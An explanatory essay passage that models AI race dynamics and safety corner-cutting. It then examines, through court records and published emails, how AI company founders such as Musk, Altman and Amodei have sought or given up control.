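A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A leader who valued a rival's success at 0.1 would have an enmity of 0.9.

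In the simplest case nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount gains a slightly better chance of winning, equal to the reduction divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level (s) times the enmity. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. When the gain and the loss balance, s × e ÷ μ equals 1 ÷ n, so each team chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n). The probability of disaster is:

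1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

If μ is at least as large as e × n, the teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.

In a second version, every team can see every other team's capability. The strongest team always wins, and the size of its lead limits how careful it is. With enmity of 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. The table applies the two formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Disaster if everybody knows |
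|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More enmity always makes disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many competitors.

The formula treats enmity the same whatever its source. A founder may fear a rival's victory because his shares would become worthless, because he is vain, or because he thinks the rival would enslave the world. A profit-seeking founder could in principle reduce his enmity by owning some of the rival's shares, but that would not reassure one who fears enslavement.

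The model also assumes that every team feels the same enmity and chooses its safety level once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that this rules out teams watching each other and adjusting. In its own model, firms earn more the further ahead they are, but every advance at the frontier adds to a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high compared with profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop.

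*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms while safety knowledge improves at a steady pace. The further the leading firm runs ahead of that knowledge, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises these results, high risk rules out racing forever, and hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace.

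This last result conflicts with that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance was safest. The results differ because the newer models let firms respond to each other. A firm that chooses only once has reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, but in a longer race it can also see a rival slow down, which is a reason to slow down too. The later result seems the better guide to AI companies, which compete for years. Although the firms in these newer models care only about profit, stopping can still be in their interest because a disaster would ruin them too. A leader with an enmity of 1 doesn't have this reason to stop, since he considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

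An experiment offers some evidence on whether fear or a taste for risk drives people in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants compete in pairs over at least five rounds. In each round, a participant chose safe development, which moved her forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved her one and a half steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that she would suffer a setback if she won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

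Both predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their willingness to take risks in a separate task did not predict how often they chose unsafe development. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the most reliable was that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had.

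Falling behind also seemed to make people less careful, but the evidence is weaker than the article's title implies. The effect was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Unsafe winners also harmed only themselves. Still, the experiment suggests that a rival's recklessness can make ordinary people reckless, whether or not they enjoy danger. None of the participants were acting for a cause, so the results are weak evidence about people who are.

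### Guessed values and moral limits

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues that racing to build human-level AI is not in a country's own interest, uses tables of payoffs and warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. The order can be enough to show that each side would race whatever the other did, but it isn't enough to find a break-even probability. The soloist prefers her own control to shared control, and shared control to the rival's, whether she scores shared control at 0.9 or at 0.3. But when the rival's chance is 10%, her break-even probability is 80% if the score is 0.9 and 20% if it is 0.3.

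Real leaders don't think in such scores. A leader can say publicly that he fears a rival, as some heads of AI companies have, without having a number in mind. He might also decide to take the gamble first and choose the numbers afterwards. The rival's chance of winning is especially easy to exaggerate because it is hard to check and a high estimate makes large risks look justified.

The rival's chance also depends on what the leader does. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Similarly, a soloist who prepares to seize control because she puts the rival's chance at 50% may alarm him into preparing too, raising his chance to 80%. Her threshold would then fall from 44% to 18%, and she would feel vindicated.

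A deeper objection is that some people would not seize power however good the odds. The formula gives the same choice if such a person scores his own control very low. If the partner scored it at 0.1, the same as the rival's, he would never gamble. But this treats his refusal as a judgement about results, when he may instead believe that nobody has the right to rule without consent, even if the result would be better. Many of the settlers and refugees whom Ginges and Atran surveyed refused to put a price on land or on the right of return. A leader may regard other people's right to govern themselves in the same way.

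A leader who merely dislikes seizing power will still do it if the rival is frightening enough, just as the partner changes his mind once the rival's chance rises. Outsiders can't distinguish this leader from one with a real moral limit, who would refuse, until such a rival appears, and by then it may be too late to choose a different leader. Moral limits can also give way when people redescribe what they are doing. A founder who would never stage a coup might still take "temporary" charge of a dangerous technology to protect it from thieves.

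Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to accept such limits that applies even to people who are sure of their cause. Someone who knows that well-meaning people often misjudge these decisions can follow the law or a group's vote even when he privately thinks it wrong. They call this rule "comply in action, defy in thought". The rule would have suited Zinoviev and Kamenev, who thought the Bolshevik uprising a mistake. A leader who believes that the rival will win next month would find it much harder to follow, because he would expect the rival to take control if he complied.

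## How profit-seeking and mission-driven founders take risks in business

The founder with $10 billion, the soloist and the partner were hypothetical, but real founders also choose between money, control and safety. Their choices provide a baseline for judging leaders who act for a cause. Such a leader may look reckless compared with an ordinary employee but take no more risk than someone who starts a company to get rich.

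### Wealth or control

In *The founder's dilemma* (2008), Noam Wasserman of Harvard Business School argued that founders can rarely both make as much money as possible and stay in charge. Founders who give up more equity to attract partners, employees and investors build more valuable companies, but the extra value usually comes after an experienced manager has replaced them as chief executive. Wasserman calls this a choice between being "rich" and being "king".

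Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, and within about two years he gave investors three of the five seats on its board. When the company next needed money, the board replaced him. His successor sold Wily for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could never have created so much value, but he regretted the decisions that had cost him his job, and at his next company he made sure to keep control. The founder of Steria, an IT firm, wanted to be "master of his own destiny" and refused outside investors. He remained chief executive, and the company's growth slowed markedly.

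Cirne's experience is common. In the video *Founder's Dilemmas*, Wasserman says that almost half the founders in his data had lost the top job about four years after starting their companies, and that three quarters of those had been fired.

Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, estimated what it costs founders to stay in control, using surveys of 6,130 private American companies in technology and the life sciences. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held more than half the board seats. Each point was associated with a 17.1% to 22.0% lower valuation when the company last raised money, so a company with both points would be worth 31% to 39% less than one with neither.

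Control may not cause the whole gap. Investors are more willing to join a company that already looks likely to succeed, and Wasserman allows that the influence may run both ways. A higher valuation also doesn't always make the founder richer. A founder who owns 60% of a company worth $78 million has a more valuable stake than one who owns 20% of a company worth $100 million.

Even so, many founders seem willing to give up money for control, often by being cautious. Steria's founder took no money from outside investors. A founder who wants to get rich is more likely to turn to venture capitalists, who may add pressure to "swing for the fences", as strategy+business' *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value* points out. Such investors own parts of many companies, so they can afford for most of them to fail if one makes a fortune, but the founder usually has only one company.

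Wasserman's "rich" and "king" types reveal little about founders' missions. In Fortune's *Sometimes it's good to be a sellout* (2011), he names Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as a better example of a king than Steve Jobs, because Wozniak dreamed of bringing computing power to the masses. Yet Wozniak sold some of his own shares cheaply to early employees before Apple went public, which someone hungry for control would be unlikely to do. A founder writing in University Affairs' *The ‘Founder’s Dilemma’* objects that the two types are inaccurate simplifications, since most founders the writer has met, at least in science and technology, wanted neither wealth nor power. Some founders of AI companies have also fought over control, but they say that much more than a company is at stake.

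### Chief executives who overrate their companies

A founder may also take a risk because he doesn't see it. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) looked for such people among the CEOs of large American companies by studying how they handled their own stock options.

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the fixed price is $100 and the share trades at $140, the holder can make $40. Executives' options typically last ten years, and the holder can almost always use them after four. A chief executive's pay and career already depend on one company, so a cautious person would cash in early and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they kept an option into its final year when the share price was at least 40% above the fixed price as that year began.

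About 20% of chief executives met this test in data for 1980 to 1994, and about 40% in later data, according to Malmendier and Tate's review *Behavioral CEOs* (2015). Part of the rise may come from the growth of option pay, which gave more chief executives the chance to qualify. The measure is also imprecise. Malmendier and Tate built it from two databases that should have given the same results, but the correlation between them was only 0.56.

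Overconfident chief executives overrate their projects, so they want to invest more. But they also think the stock market undervalues their company, so they are reluctant to raise money by selling new shares. They therefore overspend when the company has plenty of cash and may spend too little when it doesn't. Malmendier and Tate also found that overconfident chief executives make more acquisitions than others, and that share prices react worse to their announcements.

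Malmendier and Tate point out that stories of spectacular failures are not systematic evidence that chief executives are overconfident. For example, after AOL merged with Time Warner in 2000, the combined company wrote down $54 billion, and commentators blamed the "hubris" of AOL's Steve Case, although many had praised the deal at first. In surveys, which are better evidence, American chief financial officers between 2001 and 2011 gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's future return. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time.

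Overconfidence can still help a company. Several studies link overconfident chief executives to more successful innovation, especially in competitive industries, and boards seem to choose them when a change of strategy calls for boldness. But Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2022) compared the option measure of overconfidence with detailed personality assessments and found that executives it classifies as overconfident also tend to have lower ability. Some of their poor decisions may come from lack of skill.

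Founders appear to be more overconfident than hired chief executives. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared the two groups in the S&P 1500, an index of listed American companies, between 2008 and 2012. The founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and in calls with investors, and their companies' performance did not seem to explain the difference. They were also more likely to forecast earnings too high and to keep stock options they could have exercised at a profit.

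These results fit an earlier finding, which Lee and colleagues cite, that founder-run companies invest 22% more in research and development and 38% more in capital equipment. The extra spending isn't necessarily reckless. *Til Death Do Us Part* (Fitzgerald, 2022) describes considerable disagreement about whether founders make their companies more or less valuable.

None of these studies examined why the founders started their companies. A founder may overrate his prospects because he believes in a cause, because he is vain, or because one success has persuaded him that he cannot fail. There is probably also a selection effect, since people who judge the odds soberly are less likely to start a company.

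### Why people who want money also gamble

A profit-seeker who sees the odds clearly may still make a bad bet if other people will bear the loss. For example, a chief executive might have options to buy shares at $100. A safe plan would raise the share price to $105. A risky plan has an even chance of raising it to $140 or lowering it to $40, for an average of $90. Shareholders should prefer the safe plan, which is worth $15 more per share. But each option pays $5 under the safe plan and an average of $20 under the risky one, because it pays $40 if the risky plan works and nothing if it fails.

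Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they put in, has a similar effect when a company is close to bankruptcy. Suppose a company has $100 million and owes $120 million. If nothing changes, its creditors will take everything. The owner could instead stake the $100 million on a venture that has a 10% chance of returning $300 million and otherwise returns nothing. The venture loses $70 million on average. But the owner's average payoff rises from nothing to $18 million, while the creditors' falls from $100 million to $12 million.

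Heads of state in danger of losing office seldom seemed to take long-shot gambles to keep it. Business owners have more reason to gamble to save their companies, because the law protects their homes and their freedom if they fail without committing fraud.

Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore for the British bank Barings, gambled in this way. He hid his losses in a secret account and bet larger and larger sums to win them back, while his reported profits earned him large bonuses. The hidden losses grew from about £23 million at the end of 1993 to £208 million a year later. In January 1995 an earthquake in Kobe pushed down Japanese share prices, and Leeson bet even more on a recovery. By the end of February he had lost about £827 million, more than the bank's capital. The Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1, and Leeson went to prison.

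Options and limited liability raise F, the value of failure in the break-even formula, and so lower the chance of success a person needs to justify a risk. They would not protect someone who tried to seize power and failed. A founder who gambles with his shareholders' money may therefore be unwilling to risk his own freedom, so his business record is only weak evidence of how he would judge an attempt to seize power.

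### Cheating and taking risks for other people

Experiments have tested whether people behave differently when someone else benefits. This research calls for caution, because in 2021 the journal *PNAS* retracted a famous study of dishonesty after other researchers found signs that its data were fabricated.

In *Cheating More When the Spoils Are Split* (2011), the psychologist Scott Wiltermuth reported that people cheated more when they shared the gains with someone else, even an anonymous stranger, than when they kept everything. In most of his studies, sharing also made the cheating seem less unethical to them. In *Between Me and We* (2017), Klein, Thielmann and colleagues tested whether people's own profit or the benefit to others had more effect on cheating. Participants reported the results of coin tosses that nobody could check. Across six versions of the game, the cheater's own profit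 fell while the benefit to others rose by the same amount. Both affected cheating, but people's own profit had more effect.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues gave a large sample of Danes choices between gambles (*Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, 2016). When losses were possible, participants took more risk for others than for themselves, apparently because other people's losses troubled them less. They chose the same way for others as for themselves when no one could lose money. The finding would apply to a trader as much as to a revolutionary.

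In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016), the economist Christine Exley found that participants treated risks to a charity's money much like risks to their own when they did not have to choose between the two. People therefore don't seem to become bolder just because the money will go to a good cause. The stakes in all these experiments were small, though, and few participants could have had anything like a mission.

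### Sam Bankman-Fried's case for taking risks

Sam Bankman-Fried belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and he went into finance to give his earnings away. He thought that donors should take bigger risks than other people, and he said that additional money for charity stays almost as valuable even when the sums are enormous.

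Sam Bankman-Fried gave an example on Twitter in 2020. Suppose a gambler with $100,000 is offered a bet with a one-in-ten chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly criterion, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, gives a stake of about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would stake something like $50,000, despite a 90% chance of losing it, because he valued each extra dollar almost equally.

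In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried on a podcast whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided that a second Earth really would double the value. Cowen suggested that playing again and again would end in nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead end in something enormously valuable.

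His reply is consistent with the arithmetic. Each round multiplies the average value by 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by 22%. But the chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. Winning all ten leaves 1,024 Earths, and losing any round leaves none. Someone who cares only about the average should keep playing, even as ruin becomes almost certain.

Most people take this result as a reason to reject the rule. Even someone who accepts the rule should doubt that it always applies to charity. A donor whose gift is tiny compared with what others give can reasonably treat each dollar as equally useful, since his bankruptcy would hardly affect the total. But by 2022 Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest donors, so the movement's projects depended on him staying solvent.

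### What the trial established

Bankman-Fried also owned a hedge fund, Alameda Research, that secretly received billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. Three of his closest deputies pleaded guilty and testified that he had directed them to use customers' deposits to cover shortfalls at Alameda, as Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* recounts. FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026), customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted him on seven counts in 2023, and in 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

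Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that Sam Bankman-Fried had told her he would flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as winning would make the world more than twice as good. She also said he thought that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his moral outlook and that only the greatest total benefit mattered.

Kaplan, too, described Bankman-Fried as a gambler. At the sentencing, he said Bankman-Fried had known he was doing wrong and had made a very bad bet on whether he would be caught, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously*. By that account, Bankman-Fried knowingly took a risk and also misjudged the odds.

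A federal appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction in June 2026, and in September he asked the Supreme Court to overturn it. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) says the Court should decide later this year whether to hear the case. In his petition, he argues that the jury should have heard that FTX always had enough assets to repay its customers, who have since got their money back with interest. He also calls the order to forfeit $11 billion an excessive fine. He has asked Donald Trump for a pardon, but the White House has publicly declined to give one.

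The appeals court had already rejected the argument about repayment, because someone can commit fraud without intending to cause victims a net loss. Repayment is also a weak defence of the gamble, since a good outcome does not show that the risk was safe, and Bankman-Fried's customers had never agreed to take it. The bankruptcy managers also repaid customers based on the value of their holdings in November 2022, so those who held bitcoin missed its later rise.

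### Whether the mission was a cover

Bankman-Fried may have believed what he said about charity, and those beliefs may have led him to commit crimes. He had given away a large part of his salary before he was rich, and FTX's charitable fund gave out more than $100 million. Someone who values each extra dollar as much as the last and sees nothing wrong with lying for a good result might well use customers' deposits to make a promising bet.

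But the charitable aim could also have been a cover for ordinary fraud. The appeals court wrote that Bankman-Fried had used FTX as his "personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments. Ellison testified that he had swapped a luxury car for a Toyota Corolla because it was better for his image. Shortly after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him by message whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, but that this wasn't all of it. When she published the messages, he said he had been venting and had not expected them to become public.

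Both readings can explain the last months without an unusual motive. When lenders demanded their money back in 2022, Bankman-Fried faced ruin and covered the shortfall with other people's deposits, much as Leeson had. His earlier investments are harder to explain as a bid for survival. His stated view of risk fits them better, but so does the confidence of a founder who had succeeded at almost everything. If the belief played a part, it probably did so by letting him tell himself that the money would save lives, when a profit-seeker in his position would have had to admit to himself that he was stealing.

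## Judging what AI company leaders want from their words and costly choices

Even a trial at which his closest deputies testified didn't settle whether Sam Bankman-Fried meant what he said about charity. We have less evidence about the heads of AI companies, and most of it is what they have chosen to say in public. Political scientists have the same problem with presidents and dictators, who don't take personality tests for researchers, so they score leaders at a distance, using the words in their speeches and interviews.

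### Scoring leaders from their speeches

Operational code analysis is one method, and it grew out of Nathan Leites's work on the rules that Soviet leaders followed. An operational code is a set of beliefs about what the political world is like and which methods work in it. Leites analyzed texts by reading them, but researchers now mostly use software that finds each verb and records whether the speaker's side or somebody else is acting, and whether the action is cooperative, like a promise, or hostile, like a threat. The share of cooperative verbs minus the share of hostile ones gives a score between −1 and +1.

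Suppose a president's speeches contain 20 verbs about what his own government does, 14 of them cooperative and 6 hostile. His score for his own methods is the cooperative share minus the hostile share, 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.4. If the speeches also contain 20 verbs about other governments, 5 cooperative and 15 hostile, his score for the political world is −0.5. He would appear to favor cooperation but see other governments as mostly hostile.

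Researchers who compared George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton in this way found Bush less cooperative and less flexible. The presidents' beliefs had more effect when the United States was in a strong position and had no vital interests at stake, so beliefs may matter most when a leader has room to choose.

The political scientist Margaret Hermann developed the other main method, Leadership Trait Analysis. It scores seven traits: belief in one's ability to control events, need for power, conceptual complexity, self-confidence, bias towards one's own group, distrust of others, and focus on tasks over relationships. To score self-confidence, researchers look at every "I", "me" and "my" and calculate how often the speaker is starting something, in charge or receiving praise. They compare the result with the scores of more than 250 world leaders.

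*Personality and International Politics* (Kaarbo, 2018) reviews what these scores can predict. In 1980 Hermann compared the traits of 80 heads of government with more than 12,000 foreign policy events, and found that leaders with a high need for power were less likely to act jointly with other countries. A later study of 39 leaders in 154 crises found that their traits correlated with how violently their states behaved. *Leadership Distrust, Need for Power, and the Initiation of Militarized Interstate Disputes* (Smith, 2014), a master's thesis covering 1,601 cases, found that leaders who started disputes scored higher on both distrust and need for power. These results are statistically significant, but with so many cases even a small difference can be significant.

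The scores are most relevant to gambles for control when they predict how leaders treat limits on their power. Hermann expects leaders who need power and believe they can control events to challenge such limits. Jonathan Keller, who led the study of 154 crises, used a different combination of traits, including distrust and nationalism, so the same leader could count as a challenger under one scheme but not the other.

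Critics object that leaders often don't write their own speeches, and that they adapt their words to the audience or lie. Researchers respond by using interviews instead of prepared texts, and some argue that a leader's public personality matters more for policy than the private one. *The political universe of Lyndon B. Johnson and his advisors* (2000) compares Johnson's public statements about Vietnam with his advisers' private beliefs. This check is useful but imperfect, because the advisers' beliefs may have differed from Johnson's own.

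Scoring the head of an AI company would be harder still. The comparison group is made up of politicians, whereas a chief executive speaks to investors, often with lawyers checking his words. None of the seven traits measures belief in a cause. A leader may also seem modest about one kind of power while holding on to another. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary during the invasion of Iraq, thought world events were largely beyond anyone's control, yet he fought hard to control his own department. A founder who speaks humbly about history could likewise be domineering in the boardroom.

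### Why talk of a mission is weak evidence

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Talking about a mission can even benefit the speaker, because it helps a company recruit staff and raise money.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this benefit in a January 2018 email to Elon Musk and others, which OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Musk. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", Brockman wrote. To keep it, he said, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a non-profit, put more effort into safety, and be perceived as a place that served the research community. He also wrote that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI lost recruits, so its mission was probably making up for lower salaries.

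A sincere person would also notice that people admired the mission, so none of this shows that Brockman was insincere. But someone who cared only about money would have had good reason to say the same things. Suppose an observer thinks a founder is equally likely to be sincere or to be using his mission as a cover. If 95% of sincere founders and 90% of insincere ones would talk about a mission, hearing him do so should raise her confidence that he is sincere only from 50% to 51%. If 60% of sincere founders and 15% of insincere ones would turn down a fortune for the mission, seeing him do that should raise it to 80%. These percentages are invented, but they show that a choice can be better evidence than talk when sincere founders are much more likely than insincere ones to make it.

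Even a costly choice may be misleading. By Bernoulli's formula, a billionaire who gives up another billion loses little satisfaction. He may also get something in return, such as the trust of regulators or employees. Above all, refusing money doesn't distinguish a leader with a mission from one who just wants to be in charge, because both might give up money to keep running the company. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the leader let others have the power to overrule or dismiss him, and how he reacted when they used it.

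### The 2017 negotiations over OpenAI

The best-documented choices about control come from OpenAI's early years. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Google had bought DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's London AI company, the year before. OpenAI's founders therefore had both a mission and a feared rival from the start.

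In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be sound advice for hiring engineers, but a leader who overestimates a rival, as the soloist did, will accept worse odds in a gamble for control.

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they began to negotiate the terms of a for-profit company. Most of what is publicly known about these talks comes from letters that OpenAI chose to publish, with some passages blacked out. Musk wanted to be chief executive. According to a message from Shivon Zilis, a go-between, he also seemed unwilling to accept less than 50% to 60% of the shares. OpenAI says he told the others on a call that he didn't care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

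In an email that September, Musk proposed appointing four directors himself, with three seats for the three other founders. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 members, or 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". At 16 he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He wrote that if everyone else on the board were truly against him and the founders, "we should probably lose".

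But Musk's rules could have prevented the change he promised. A new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have blocked an appointment. With four of the first seven seats, Musk's directors could have stopped the board from growing and kept their majority indefinitely. The other founders could also have blocked new directors, but that would only have preserved his majority. Musk may not have intended this. He wrote the email late at night, said he was very tired, and was only sketching an idea.

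On 20 September Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman under the heading "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do). Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they thought he had shown during the negotiation how important absolute control was to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, though he also said he hated the job. They feared that he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary".

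Musk had worried that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. Brockman and Sutskever shared the worry, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, though they weren't accusing him of planning to. Their argument holds even if he was sincere, because it depends on what the company's structure would let him do if he changed his mind.

They also questioned Altman, who wanted to be chief executive too. They said they didn't understand why the title mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They may have been thinking of the political platform he had published that July, when he was looking for candidates to run on it in California. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported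 their doubts when OpenAI published the letter.

Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that they had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their own equity was good enough. The prospect of money had made them less careful about who else might have control, though it hadn't made them want to take it themselves.

Within minutes Musk replied that he had had enough. He told the others to go off on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In the published exchange he didn't answer the questions about his motives.

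A few months later Musk told the others that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and proposed that it join Tesla, his car company. The team refused, and he left the board in February 2018. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, he asked it to state that he had no financial interest in it, and OpenAI says he declined shares more than once. Someone who mainly wanted money would hardly have done that. But his behaviour is equally consistent with believing that only he could be trusted to protect the mission and with liking to be in charge.

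Musk's donations are also open to both readings. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI started, he wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. He gave less than $45 million, which was far less than he had promised but still a large gift to an organisation that could not pay him back.

### Musk's lawsuit and what it settled

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, alleging that they had "stolen a charity" by moving to a structure with a for-profit arm. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) puts his early donations at $38 million. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the company's restructuring. He also sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026).

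On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, an advisory jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, because he had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims. The verdict didn't decide whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's mission. Musk made the same point, insisted that they had enriched themselves and that the only question was when, and announced an appeal (The Free Press Journal, *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*). Antitrust claims about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money remained unresolved (SFist, *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI*, 2026).

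Each side used the other's conduct to question its motives. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit company, tried to gain control of it, and sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. One of them, William Savitt, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk told the court that he had been a fool to provide free funding for a start-up. His request that the damages go to charity supports his account, but a rival who wanted to cripple OpenAI could have made the same request.

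In 2017 Brockman asked himself in his private diary, later a trial exhibit, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI said that Musk's lawyers were quoting the diary out of context. A diary is better evidence than a speech because its writer isn't trying to impress investors, but this one line shows only that Brockman thought about money, which he and Sutskever had already admitted in their letter.

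The exhibits also included texts in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed buying OpenAI together. In February 2025 Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Zuckerberg did not join the bid, and the board rejected the offer. By then both men ran companies that competed with OpenAI, and Musk's offer, like his terms in 2017, would have put him in charge.

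### Musk and the robot army

Musk has spoken most directly about his own control when discussing Tesla, which is developing humanoid robots. In January 2024 he posted that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes. He wrote that this would be enough to be influential, "but not so much that I can't be overturned". More than six years earlier, he had called the same share his minimum comfort level at OpenAI.

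On a call with investors in October 2025, Elon Musk asked whether, if he built an enormous "robot army", shareholders might oust him. He said he wanted "a strong influence" over it, but not so much that they couldn't fire him if he went insane. Two weeks later, shareholders approved a pay plan that could raise his stake in Tesla to about a quarter if the company meets very ambitious targets. The shares could be worth about $1 trillion, though he said he wanted the votes and was not going to spend the money.

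Musk could still be outvoted with a quarter of Tesla's votes, and he has said that this should be possible. But he may be seeking only as much control as he thinks Tesla's shareholders would accept. At SpaceX, which now owns xAI, he has long held a majority of the votes. Even if he fears that someone less careful might end up running Tesla's robots, any founder could make the same argument for keeping his job.

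### Altman's missing shares

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and was doing the job because he loved it. He had only a small, indirect stake through an investment fund. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, he again received no equity. A large stake in the company, now valued at $852 billion, would have made him one of the richest people in the world.

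This is a substantial sacrifice, but it has other possible explanations. Altman has said that the non-profit's rules required most of its directors to have no stake in the company. He was already wealthy from other investments, including some in companies that do business with OpenAI. Having no shares did not make him less powerful, because he still ran the company. Brockman and Sutskever had asked about his wish for the top job, and giving up shares does not explain that wish.

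At a conference in June 2023, Altman said that no one person should be trusted with AI and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him five months later, but he returned within days, after new directors had replaced most of the old ones. He may have thought that the directors were wrong or that the company would collapse without him, but the board's power to fire him did not work as the check he had said was important.

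### Amodei on prophets and companies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei objected to AI leaders who talk as if their mission were to bring about a new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it was dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, or to describe technical goals in religious terms. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he acknowledged that it was awkward for the head of an AI company to say that AI companies might seize power.

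These remarks are unusual, but he gives up little by making them. A leader who warns about companies like his own may seem more trustworthy, which helps attract employees and customers. Amodei could also be sincere about the danger and still believe that Anthropic is safer than its rivals. Every leader in the unilateralist's curse is tempted to believe the same of herself.

Some of Amodei's choices put more money at stake. He and Anthropic's other co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though the pledge will cost them only if they keep it. In February 2026 he risked a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million by refusing to drop the company's bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, saying he could not in good conscience agree. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Pentagon officials objected that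 a private company should not decide how the military uses its tools, and to them the refusal looked like an attempt to keep control.

Amodei has given way on other principles. In a memo that leaked in July 2025, he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although this might enrich dictators. He wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. The money would help the company stay at the frontier, where he thinks it can do the most good, but a chief executive who wanted only growth would have made the same decision.

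Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules. The trust has never tried to dismiss Amodei, so nobody knows how he would respond.

### Hassabis and Zuckerberg

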